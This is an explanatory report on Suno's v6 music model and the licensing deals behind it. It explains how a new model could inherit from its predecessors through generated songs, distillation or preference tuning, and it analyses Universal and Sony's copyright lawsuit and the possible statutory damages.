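In the first case, the Warner settlement ended the Warner companies' claims over the copying of their sound recordings for training. The companies left the case in January 2026, seven months before the judge allowed the claim about YouTube's technical protection, so they never litigated that claim there.

Warner's press release has only one sentence on the subject, which says that the deal "settles previous litigation between the companies". MLex's *Warner Music, Suno reach licensing agreement to settle US copyright claims* likewise describes the end of the US litigation. It is not public whether Warner also gave up claims over recordings not listed in the suit, copying in other countries or Warner Chappell's compositions. Warner probably gave up more than the claims in the suit, because a company in Suno's position would normally insist on a broad release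 to prevent Warner from suing again over the rest of its catalogue, but only the contract could confirm this. Schwarzkopp also pointed out that nobody had disclosed whether Warner's artists were compensated for Suno's past use of their music.

BMG's public statement goes further than Warner's. BMG was not a plaintiff in the labels' lawsuit, but its agreement settles "prior use of BMG recordings and publishing works", so it covers both copyrights. The statement does not limit that settlement to artists who take part in v6. BMG could therefore have settled the past claims of artists who refuse to let Suno use their music in future, provided it had the right to do so.

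Believe did not mention past use. In April it had classed Suno among "pirate studios" and started blocking songs made with it. Its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said at the time that music from the models Suno had already trained was "illegal". The September deal lifted the block only for songs from the new models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Any release of past claims would have to be in the private contract, and even then it might not cover everyone. Self-releasing artists on TuneCore generally keep the rights to their recordings, and a distributor cannot give up their claims without authority to do so.

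For the same reason, none of the three deals settles the claims of outside publishers and songwriters whose compositions appear on the partners' recordings. The German and Danish collecting societies GEMA and Koda continued their own cases when Warner settled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*.

### What Suno has not disclosed

Suno does not appear to have added much to its account of the v6 data since September. The following remain unknown:

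- how many recordings or hours of music it used
- which tracks, artists or catalogues Warner supplied
- how much of the data came from each partner and from users
- whether it used any music from outside the three deals
- whether v6 now includes the BMG and Believe music that was still arriving at launch
- whether anyone outside Suno and its partners has audited or certified the data

An artist on a Warner label cannot find out from public sources whether Suno trained v6 on their recordings and would have to ask Warner. Independent artists without a deal have nobody comparable to ask.

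Universal and Sony could check Brody's statement about their recordings by fingerprinting the v6 files, as they did with the earlier training data. They would first need the court to give them access in the second case, which Suno has asked it to pause. Fingerprinting would be less useful for compositions, since it would not normally flag a Warner artist's cover of a song that Universal publishes.

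## Can a model trained from scratch still learn from its predecessors?

A model trained from scratch can still learn from its predecessors, because "from scratch" describes only how its weights started out. Suno could begin v6 with new weights and a new collection of music and still train it on songs that the earlier models generated, on those models' predictions, or on users' choices between their songs. Suno has confirmed that it drew on preferences from its earlier models. It has not disclosed its method, so the public can't tell whether anything else carried over. Universal and Sony's allegation that v6 uses unlicensed music indirectly depends on what carried over.

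### Training on generated songs

The simplest way for a new model to learn from an earlier one is to train on songs the earlier model generated. A song from v5.5 can be used for training like any other audio file. It is more convenient than a commercial recording in one respect, because Suno already has the lyrics and style description that produced it.

In *Muse*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai trained a song model on Suno's output. They had Suno v5 generate about 118,000 songs from lyrics and style labels that a language model had written, and kept the 116,489 that lasted between two and six minutes, about 7,771 hours of music. They started from a small text model, so Muse contains none of Suno's weights. Training took less than 18 hours on eight graphics processors.

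On SongEval, an automatic rating of song quality, Muse scored between 3.87 and 4.06 on five measures, while Suno v5 scored between 4.43 and 4.60. LeVo, the best of the four open models in the comparison, scored between 3.35 and 3.58, although it is more than eight times as large as Muse. The comparison probably favors Muse a little because the test prompts came from the same collection as its training songs. Still, Muse got most of the way to Suno's scores after training on only as many songs as Suno, at 7 million a day, generates in about 24 minutes.

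Jiang and colleagues call their dataset "fully licensed" and say they built it without copyrighted source audio. But Billboard reported early in 2026 that Suno was training its model on copyrighted songs without a licence. A dataset can therefore contain no commercial recordings and still depend heavily on them. The scores show that Muse learned to make fairly good songs from another model's songs, but not whether it can reproduce any particular recording.

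Some evidence suggests that Suno also trains on generated songs. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists user "Content" as the first source, and the terms of service define this to include the songs Suno generates for users. Suno also confirms that it uses synthetic data. It puts its training data at over 100 million music files and describes the volume available as "consistent with the number of outputs that have been generated using the Service".

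The disclosure is undated and does not mention v6, so Suno may have used generated songs to train other models but not v6. It is also an incomplete account of the earlier models, because it leaves out the YouTube audio that Suno has admitted to using.

Replying to the second case, Suno said it had trained v6 on licensed content, "les créations des utilisateurs" (users' creations) and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). Users' creations could well mean generated songs, which adds to the uncertainty. But the French wording is Begeek's paraphrase, and Suno told Music Business Worldwide more precisely that the user data was preference data.

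### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of an older one, the teacher. The simplest version, hard distillation, uses the teacher's finished outputs as training examples. Muse is close to this, and hard distillation differs from ordinary training on generated songs mostly in its purpose.

Soft distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a model builds a song out of audio codes, one after another. At some point the teacher might give one code a probability of 60%, a second 30%, and all the others together 10%. The finished song records only the code that the teacher picked. In soft distillation, the student learns to match all the probabilities, usually by reducing a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

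KL = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

The sum covers all possible next codes and is zero when the two models agree. If the student gave the same three options 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence would be about 0.04. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this divergence at every step of every song.

A developer can even let the student generate the songs and use the teacher only to score each step, a method known as on-policy distillation. No finished song from the old model then enters the training data, although the old model still influences every adjustment to the student. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists a full-song system by Dai and colleagues that already uses this method.

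Soft distillation is easiest when both models use the same codes. When Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) distilled between different families of language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they had to restrict the comparison to the codes that both families shared. If Suno changed how it turns sound into codes for v6, soft distillation from v5.5 would have been harder. Suno could still have trained v6 on finished songs from v5.5, because any music model can train on an audio file.

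### Tuning on preferences

A user's choice between Suno's two versions of a song records only "first" or "second", which is useless for training unless the developer also knows something about the two songs. Suno's statement that its user data means preference data therefore leaves open whether it also used the songs themselves to train v6. Most of the songs users had compared by launch day must have come from earlier models, since the public could not use v6 before then.

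Developers commonly interpret such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s. It gives each song a score r and assumes that:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Two songs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If song a scores 2 and song b scores 1, users should choose a about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%.

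The scores can come from a separate reward model, which estimates how much people will like a song. Suno could train a reward model on songs from its older models and people's choices between them, then have v6 generate new songs and use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring ones more likely. v6 would then receive only scores for its own songs. Before v6 came out, Shulman told Sequoia Capital that Suno feeds preferences back into its models through reinforcement learning. That fits this approach, but he gave no details.

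Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It works with the probability that the model itself assigns to each song. If w is the song the user chose and l is the one they rejected, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − log(p(l) / p_ref(l))])

Here p is a song's probability under the model in training, and p_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before tuning. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen song by 6 and lowers that of the rejected song by 4, then with β set to 0.1 the sigmoid's input is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, and the loss falls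 to 0.31.

Calculating p(w) and p(l) requires running both songs through the model from beginning to end. If Suno used DPO on pairs from its earlier models, it put those models' songs into v6's training, including the ones that users rejected. Unlike ordinary training, DPO pushes the model towards one song and away from the other, so whatever the two have in common should largely cancel out, and the model should learn mainly from the difference between them.

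*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* lists song models tuned with DPO and others tuned with reinforcement learning, so either would be a normal choice for Suno. Suno could have avoided using its old songs by having testers compare pairs generated by early versions of v6. But the "preference learnings" that Brody mentioned to Axios suggest that those pairs were not its only source of preference data.

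### One day of choices, in bytes

It matters a lot whether Suno used the songs themselves or only users' choices between them. Suno generates 7 million songs a day, according to an investor pitch deck cited by Billboard. If all of those songs came in pairs and users picked a favourite every time, a day's preferences would amount to 3.5 million choices of one bit each, or 437,500 bytes, which is less than half a megabyte. The real figure must be lower, because many people won't choose.

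Suppose each song lasts three minutes and Suno stores 48,000 measurements a second at 4 bytes each, the format Shulman has described. One song then takes up about 34.6 megabytes per audio channel, and 7 million songs take up about 242 terabytes, more than 500 million times as much data as the choices. As MP3 files at 128 kilobits a second, the songs would still fill about 20 terabytes.

File size limits how much information users' choices can carry, though it's a crude measure of what a model can learn, since most of the data in an audio file is repetitive or inaudible. A three-minute MP3 takes up more space than six days of choices by all of Suno's users. The choices might reveal that people like louder vocals or shorter introductions, but they can't contain Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode".

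If the songs are included, that limit no longer applies. v6 could pick up the older models' typical voices, arrangements and production, along with any passages those models had memorised. A reward model falls somewhere in between. It has processed the old songs, but each score it gives v6 contains very little information, so Suno would need a great many scores to pass on anything specific.

### Do memorised passages carry over?

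*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes the basic argument for concern, which is that training a student model on a teacher model's outputs exposes the student to any training data the teacher can reproduce. Suno's earlier models may sometimes have reproduced training data, judging by the labels' output tests in 2024. Experiments so far suggest that students inherit only a small part of what their teachers memorised, though all the experiments described below used text, images or artificial data, not music.

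Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a large teacher model on a million passages of web text. They trained a smaller student on the same passages by soft distillation, and a control model of the same size as the student on those passages without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 of its tokens (words or parts of words), reproduced the next 50 exactly. The student memorised 0.07% of the passages, the control 0.17% and the teacher 0.33%.

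To find out what came from the teacher, they looked at the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the control had not. The soft-distilled student had memorised 18 of them. A second student, trained by hard distillation on text that the teacher had generated, had memorised 50. Both numbers are small, but training on the teacher's finished outputs passed on almost three times as many passages as training on its probabilities. This is relevant to Suno because it has an abundance of finished songs.

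The experiment differs from Suno's situation in two ways. The soft-distilled student was trained on the original passages, whereas v6 might have been exposed to Universal's recordings only through the older models' songs. Borkar and colleagues also generated the text for hard distillation by prompting the teacher with the openings of its training passages, which makes recitation more likely than an ordinary request for a new song would.

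Image models show a similar drop. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) studied a form of distillation that lets a model generate an image in one or a few steps instead of many. They used small training sets so that the teachers would memorise a lot. With 3,000 training images, 21.68% of the teacher's pictures were near-copies of a training image, against 2.83% of the student's. With 7,000 images from a different collection, the share fell from 30.25% to 2.65%. Picture quality stayed about the same. The students started from pretrained weights, not from scratch, so the experiment can't show directly what would happen in a model like v6.

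Both results make it unlikely that a new model would inherit recordings wholesale, but they don't rule it out. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teacher models memorise random data, which had no pattern to learn. They trained student models on the teachers' probabilities for one part of the data and tested them on the rest. The students still got some of the unseen part right, and in some cases all of it. With enough probabilities to learn from, a student could reconstruct the teacher's behaviour on every possible input. These tasks were small, artificial and much simpler than a catalogue of songs, but they show that a student can sometimes learn what its teacher memorised without seeing the original data.

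### Can a model pass on traits that nobody can hear?

Generated data can also carry traits that aren't obvious in the data itself. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy answered "cat" more often than it had before the training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

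Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that had started from different weights. Their explanation was that a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student closer to the teacher in general if both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the student can decode the hidden signal only if its internal structure resembles the teacher's. If this were a strict rule, new weights would protect v6 from subliminal learning.

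Some later experiments support the rule. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports failed attempts to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. In one test, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests an ability instead of a preference. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated requests, and a student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from a different family reached 9.5% accuracy, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

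In October 2026, however, Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur between different models. They ran thousands of trials with small language models and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. This happened in 97% of trials when teacher and student came from the same model, and in those trials the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. It happened in 19% of trials when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, with a typical rise of only 0.8 points, and in 14% when the architectures differed, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. Soft distillation was more reliable and worked for 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

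Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it often depended on using the same introductory instructions in training and testing. One student's answers named wolves 50.4% of the time with the original instructions and 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues found the effect when adjusting all the weights, though in a different, much smaller model.

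Subliminal learning is therefore a minor concern for v6. Suno says it started with new weights and improved the models' design, so v6 and v5.5 are probably more like two different models than two copies of one. The traits in these experiments were also very simple, and none of the experiments involved passing on a recording. If Suno did train v6 on older models' songs, v6 would have learned far more from their audible content than through subliminal learning. The findings matter mainly if Suno filters such songs before training, because removing those that resemble known recordings may not remove every influence of the older models.

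### How to find out what v6 used

Suno's internal records would settle most of this. Each route should leave different traces:

| Route | Where to look | What would show that Suno used it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated songs | The list of v6 training files | Files that match songs in Suno's own archive |
| Distillation | Training code and logs | An earlier model running as a teacher, or saved predictions from one |
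| DPO on old pairs | The preference dataset and the loss function | Song pairs from earlier models in v6's tuning |
| Reward model | The reward model's training data | Songs and choices from earlier models |

An auditor should also look at the first saved version of the weights and at any separate component that compresses sound into codes. Such a component often has its own trained weights, and a developer can reuse it in a new model. The Muse team, for instance, used a compression component from an earlier project. Brody said that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch, from the ground up", which suggests that Suno retrained this component too, but he didn't mention it specifically.

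If the file list were incomplete, experts could fingerprint the v6 training audio and compare it with the songs that Suno keeps for its users. Audible Magic's database, which the labels used for the earlier training data, would miss any generated song that nobody had submitted to it. Suno has also committed to audio watermarking, according to Music Business Worldwide, but watermarks would make generated songs easy to spot only if the earlier models had added them.

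Another option is software that recognises AI music by its sound. Researchers can build and test such detectors with the dataset behind *Melody or Machine* (2025), which includes 27,365 songs from Suno v2 to v4. It contains none from v5 or v5.5, the models whose songs Suno would have had most reason to reuse. Detectors also mistake some human recordings for AI music, and a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 false alarms among 10 million such recordings.

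Outsiders can already repeat the labels' 2024 output tests on v6, but a licensed cover version could again explain a familiar tune. A better test would follow Borkar and colleagues' design. Experts would collect passages that v5.5 reproduces but that are not in v6's licensed music. They would then train a control model on that music alone and check whether v6 reproduces more of the passages than the control does.

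Only Suno, or experts with access to its data and to saved copies of the retired models, could run that test. If v6 reproduced clearly more of the passages, that would be strong evidence of inheritance. If it did not, Suno could still have distilled v5.5, because the soft-distilled student in the text experiment picked up fewer than 1% of the passages that only its teacher had memorised.

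## What do Universal and Sony allege about v6?

Universal and Sony allege that Suno trained v6 on songs generated by its earlier models, so v6 still exploits the recordings Suno copied to build those models. They make this argument in the second case, which they filed on 18 September 2026, nine days after Suno released v6. But their legal claims in that case concern the copying of 60,202 recordings and the downloads from YouTube, and they do not appear to have made a separate claim over v6. Their argument also faces an obstacle in US copyright law, which lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the recorded sounds themselves.

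### How the second case arose

The second case grew out of an attempt to enlarge the first. On 21 May 2026, more than three months before v6 came out, Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the lawsuit. They said they were adding works to an existing claim, with no new legal theory, and would need no more discovery from Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. The change would have raised the theoretical maximum in statutory damages from about $84 million to more than $9 billion.

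Suno objected on 4 June, mainly because of the delay. It wrote in its brief that the labels had first proposed using Audible Magic in January 2025 but took until May to explain how, and that they let another four months pass after their expert delivered the results in January 2026. Suno also complained that the labels had held up talks about testing a sample of the data by insisting that Suno first concede their ownership of an unspecified number of works. The labels blamed Suno's "ongoing refusal" to hand over its data, as Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit* reported.

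To save time, the labels had proposed that the court decide fair use first and ownership of the new works later. Suno replied that the court would then be giving an advisory opinion on recordings the labels might not own. It argued that if the labels had more claims, "the proper course is to file a separate action".

A New York ruling in Sony's case against Udio helped Suno. On 29 June the court refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to that case, and Suno submitted the decision to Judge Saylor three days later, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. Sony sued Udio again on 20 July over 30,117 recordings, Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reported.

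Judge Saylor refused the labels' request on 18 August. According to Music Business Worldwide, he wrote that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but that adding so many works would have "obvious consequences of complexity and delay". He expected the fair use ruling to resolve most of the case and thought Suno was entitled to that ruling soon. He considered two parallel lawsuits the lesser of two unappealing options, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026). The music publishers suing Anthropic had ended up with two cases in the same way.

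The labels filed a second case a month later. The plaintiffs are UMG Recordings, Capitol Records, Sony Music Entertainment and nine Sony affiliates. Their new list has 824 fewer recordings than the one the judge rejected.

Universal and Sony would probably have brought this case even if Suno had never released v6, though the launch gave them new material for the complaint. Their list contains no information about v6, because they compiled it from matches that Audible Magic had completed by 2 January 2026, eight months before the launch.

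### From recordings to songs to v6

*Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the argument. The labels say that value passed from their recordings into Suno's earlier models, then into the songs those models generated, and from those songs into v6. In their view, training a "new" model on an infringing model's output only hides the infringement. They reject the idea that v6 is a "fresh start" and call it "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They think Suno used knowledge distillation.

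*唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), another account of the complaint, compares the process to laundering. The comparison fits the labels' suspicion that Suno put much of what it learned from Universal and Sony files into v6, even if none of those files were in the v6 training data.

Suno has admitted that it trained its earlier models on tens of millions of recordings, and nobody disputes that those models generated songs. The open question is whether Suno then trained v6 on those generated songs. Universal and Sony have not inspected v6's training data, so they must rely on what Suno's executives, especially Shulman, have said in public.

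### What Shulman said, and when

According to Schwarzkopp, Suno's chief executive, Shulman, said on Billboard's podcast *On the Record*, among other places, that v6 was based on the outputs, experience and user data of the earlier versions. If Shulman did say "outputs", he conceded that v6 was based partly on the earlier models' outputs, which the company's other statements leave open. But Schwarzkopp was paraphrasing in German, and other reporters describe the remarks differently.

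Begeek reported that Suno had referred to users' interactions with its service, and that the labels take this to mean the songs from the earlier models together with preference signals. 葉 also wrote of interactions. If these accounts are right, the labels inferred that Suno was including the songs. That inference is reasonable, since people interact with Suno mostly by having it generate songs and then choosing between them, but "interactions" could equally mean only the record of those choices.

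Brody was no more precise when he told Engadget (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*) that the most important ingredient was "all of the iteration and R&D" behind the models' fine-tuning. This could refer to engineering know-how, software or a reward model trained on old songs.

Schwarzkopp doesn't date the podcast, which matters because Shulman could have been describing either a plan or a finished model. In her introduction to one episode with Shulman, the host, Kristin Robinson, said that Suno had "agreed to relaunch its models" and was still using one trained on unlicensed songs, which places the episode between the Warner deal and v6. The AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI and music, dates a Shulman interview with Billboard to March 2026, and this may be the same conversation. Shulman could have discussed v6 only as a project at that point.

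However, Schwarzkopp's earlier article on the launch drew on a Billboard interview in which Shulman discussed the "Partner Data" in v6. That suggests a second conversation around the launch, and a remark about what v6 is based on fits that conversation better. The likeliest date is therefore between about 9 September, when v6 came out, and 18 September, when the labels sued. This is an inference from the content of the remarks. If the episode dates from the spring, it is much weaker evidence of how Suno trained v6.

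Suno's response to the lawsuit may have strengthened the labels' reading. *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it trained v6 on content licensed from its partners, on interactions (including its community's contributions and preference signals), and on what its team had learned. Schwarzkopp took this as confirmation that Suno had trained v6 on the output of older versions. Suno did not say so, and "contributions" might mean typed lyrics or prompts.

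Still, Suno listed contributions separately from preference signals. On launch day it had said the user data consisted only of preference signals, not uploaded audio. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* repeated that clarification. A court would want to know whether Suno used more user data than it first indicated or its press office chose a loose phrase.

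### Three claims, none of them only about v6

PayAuthors lists three claims in the second complaint:

- direct infringement of recordings made since 1972
- direct infringement of recordings made before 1972
- circumvention of YouTube's technical protection, under section 1201(a)

The labels make separate claims for the older recordings because federal copyright did not cover American recordings made before 15 February 1972. In 2018 Congress gave those recordings similar protection in a different part of the statute.

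All three claims fit the earlier models, which Suno trained partly on audio from YouTube. PayAuthors lists no separate claim that v6 infringes, and its summary of the complaint does not mention v6.

News reports gave a different impression. Campbell's headline said that Universal and Sony claim the new models still violate their copyright, and Schwarzkopp reported that v6 infringes the rights in more than 60,000 recordings. These reports may describe the labels' argument accurately, because plaintiffs can allege something in a complaint without making it a separate claim. A US complaint usually sets out all the factual allegations first and then incorporates them by reference into each claim. The labels could therefore argue that their two infringement claims, which concern copying to train Suno's "models", already include v6. To win on that basis, they would have to prove that Suno copied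 their recordings again while making v6, and the matches from Suno's older training files cannot prove this.

The allegations about v6 help the labels even without a separate claim. Schwarzkopp reports that the labels want Suno to stop using their recordings immediately. Suno can answer that it has already withdrawn the models in question, so there is nothing left to stop. The labels then need to argue that the harm continues, and they can use the v6 allegations to do so. The allegations also give them grounds to demand v6's training files in discovery.

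### Is v6 a copy of anything?

"Fruit of the poisonous tree" is a rule about evidence in criminal cases, meant to discourage illegal searches. If the police find a key in an illegal search and the key opens a locker full of drugs, the court will normally exclude both the key and the drugs. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1939, in *Nardone v. United States*. The labels are using it as a metaphor, since the rule does not determine whether someone infringed a copyright. To win, they have to show that Suno did something only the copyright owner may do, such as reproducing a recording or making a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one).

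That list does not include taking value from a recording. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), which Suno cites in its June brief on a different point, the Supreme Court allowed a publisher to copy names and numbers from another company's phone book. The other company had worked to collect them, but copyright protects original expression, not effort. Suno can argue that a model is just as free to learn general musical knowledge, such as how a soul singer phrases a line or when a chorus should arrive.

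Section 114(b) of the copyright statute makes the labels' case harder because it gives the owner of a sound recording narrower rights than most other copyright owners. A label can object to copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording" and to derivative works that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter those sounds. It cannot object to a new recording that consists entirely of other sounds, even if they imitate the original. For example, a tribute band can reproduce every inflection on an ABBA record without the label's permission.

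So how strong the labels' case over v6 is depends on what Suno used to train it:

| What Suno may have used for v6 | What it would mean for the labels |
|---|---|
| Records of users' choices | Very little, as these contain no recorded sound |
| Songs from earlier models | A claim only where a song recaptures sounds from one of their recordings |
| An earlier model as a teacher | A claim only if that model's weights count as a copy of their recordings |
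| The old training files | An ordinary copying claim, but Brody has said that v6 contains no Universal or Sony data |

Most songs from the earlier models probably contain no sounds from an actual recording, even when they closely resemble one. Music Business Worldwide reported that in the first case, the labels said they were not currently alleging that Suno's outputs infringe, unless discovery shows that the outputs "directly or indirectly recapture portions of the Copyrighted Recordings". This is almost the wording of section 114(b). The labels' position complicates their argument about v6, because it is hard to see why Suno would infringe by training another model on a generated song that does not itself infringe.

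The labels' best answer concerns songs that contain memorised passages. If v5.5 sometimes generated a few seconds of real Universal audio and Suno saved those songs as training files for v6, Suno copied that audio again. The word "indirectly" in section 114(b) covers copies of copies, such as a dub of a pirated cassette. Suno would have made its copy before training started, so it would not matter whether v6 memorised the passage. The experiments on text and images, in which new models inherited little of what their teachers had memorised, would therefore not help Suno against this claim. The labels would have to find the passages, though, and could then claim only for the recordings that appear in them.

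The labels could also try to narrow the exception for imitation. Congress wrote it in the 1970s, with studio musicians in mind, and limited it to an "independent fixation of other sounds". The labels can argue that a generated song is not independent of their recordings, because the model computed it from weights that Suno derived from those recordings. Suno can reply that human imitators also learn from recordings, and that the test is whether the new recording contains other sounds. Suno's reading seems closer to the text. But Suno made copies of the recordings, which a musician doesn't do by listening, and a judge might read "independent" more strictly for that reason. Judge Saylor has not ruled on the question.

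Judge Saylor has already let a related claim go forward in another case against Suno. Tony Justice, a country singer, leads a proposed class action on behalf of independent artists, who argue that Suno's outputs are unauthorised derivative works of their songs. The artists identified no outputs that resembled their own music, but gave about 100 examples that resembled other people's songs. On 20 August the judge found it plausible that Suno's model had produced similar imitations of theirs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*. Suno had objected that the artists could use its public tool to look for copies themselves. The judge answered that whether they could do so was a separate question from whether Suno itself had ever used the tool to generate infringing songs.

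That distinction could help Universal and Sony if Suno generated songs internally to train v6. The ruling also suggests that they could add a claim over v6 and get it past the initial stage of the case without identifying a particular song. But Justice and his co-plaintiffs own compositions as well as recordings, and section 114(b) limits only the rights in recordings. Universal's and Sony's record labels are suing over recordings alone, so they would still have to address that limit.

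The labels' whole argument also depends on the earlier models being unlawful. If the court decides that training them was fair use, there was no infringement for Suno to pass on to v6. If it decides otherwise, the labels still have to show that Suno copied their recordings in making v6. They may do better by using v6 to argue about remedies, where a court can consider how much Suno has gained from its past copying even if v6 contains none of their sounds.

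### Suno's answer and its request for a pause

Suno told the press that the accusations were fundamentally flawed, factually and legally. Schwarzkopp concluded that the company doesn't deny doing what the labels accuse it of, only that it was illegal. This is roughly true of the earlier models but less clear for v6, because Suno also said the labels had facts wrong and did not specify which ones.

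Suno's formal answer followed on 20 October. According to PayAuthors' summary, it contains no detailed account of how Suno trained v6. Suno repeated its admissions about the earlier models and denied most of the other allegations. Its first defence is fair use. Suno argues that any copying took place in a process the public never sees, in order to make a new product.

Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse and "unclean hands", arguing that they are trying to extend a monopoly over music. Its other defences include trivial copying, invalid registrations and the claim that it had a licence, though PayAuthors does not explain which licence Suno means. Suno also argues that the labels have no standing to sue over YouTube's rolling cipher, presumably because the cipher belongs to YouTube.

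Suno could argue that the labels sued too late over the copies it made for its first models, a defence that exists partly because the labels had to start a new case. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Suno launched its tool in July 2023, more than three years before the second complaint. The labels can reply that the three years began only when they discovered the copying, or should have discovered it, and that Suno was keeping its training data secret. The limit would matter much less for v6.

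On 30 October Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the second case until he has ruled on fair use in the first. Suno had told the labels in June to file the second case separately. According to PayAuthors, Suno argued that the two cases share the same claims, facts and defences. A ruling in the first could settle whether the training was fair use, whether the labels' theory of market dilution holds and whether section 1201(a) covers the rolling cipher. Suno also reminded the judge that in his August order he had mentioned a possible pause.

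The request makes sense for the 60,202 recordings, because the court would otherwise have to examine the same training twice. The labels' best argument against it is that a ruling on the earlier models will not show what Suno used for v6. They brought the first case two years before Suno released v6, and most of the fact-finding in that case was due to end on 30 September, three weeks after the launch. Suno can answer that the labels have not made a separate claim over v6, and that in May they described the extra recordings as raising no new legal theory.

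No outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the request by early December 2026. Anthropic asked for a similar pause in March, when music publishers sued it a second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers’ Second Lawsuit* (2026). In both disputes, the AI company wants the smaller, older case decided first.

If Judge Saylor grants the whole request, Universal and Sony will probably not see v6's training files before the second half of 2027, and Suno may have replaced v6 by then. He could also grant only part of it, pausing the dispute over who owns the 60,202 recordings while letting the labels' experts inspect the data behind v6.

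## Does retiring the earlier models reduce what Suno could owe for training them?

Retiring the earlier models does little to reduce what Suno could owe. Universal and Sony are suing over copies that Suno made when it collected their recordings, processed the files and trained on them. If that copying was unlawful, Suno became liable when it made the copies, and retiring a model later does not remove that liability.

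Retiring the disputed models matters more for other parts of the dispute than for what Suno could owe for training them. Suno no longer earns money directly from these models, and it has a better argument against an injunction, a court order to stop doing something.

### One award for each recording

Under section 504 of the US copyright statute, the labels can seek either their actual losses plus the profits Suno made from the infringement, or statutory damages. Statutory damages are $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If Suno proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing, the court can reduce this to as little as $200 per work. The labels can wait until shortly before the final judgment to choose, and in the first case UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment ask for either.

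| Award per recording | First case (560) | Second case (60,202) | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, if innocent | $112,000 | $12.0 million | $12.2 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million | $45.6 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion | $1.82 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum if wilful | $84 million | $9.03 billion | $9.11 billion |

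The number of models doesn't change these totals, because a copyright owner gets one award per work for all the infringements in a lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025) explains that this applies however often a company downloads, uploads or trains on the work. If Suno used the same recording to train v3, v4 and v5.5, the labels can collect one award for it, whether or not Suno withdraws those models.

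Retirement could affect where in the statutory damages range an award falls. Juries normally set the amount, and they may consider the defendant's conduct, its profits and the need to deter others. Suno can tell a jury that it rebuilt its product and now pays for music. The labels can reply that it did so only after two years of litigation and after the earlier models had made it a multibillion-dollar company.

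If the labels choose to claim their own losses and Suno's profits instead, the date Suno retired the earlier models matters more. The labels would only have to prove Suno's revenue. Suno would then have to prove its costs and show how much of the income didn't come from the copying. Since the switch, Suno's subscription income has come from v6. To claim a share of that income, the labels would have to connect it to the earlier copying, perhaps by arguing that Suno won its subscribers with the older models. They could still claim profits from before the switch, though Suno, as a fast-growing AI company, may not have made much.

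### Why the maximum is not a forecast

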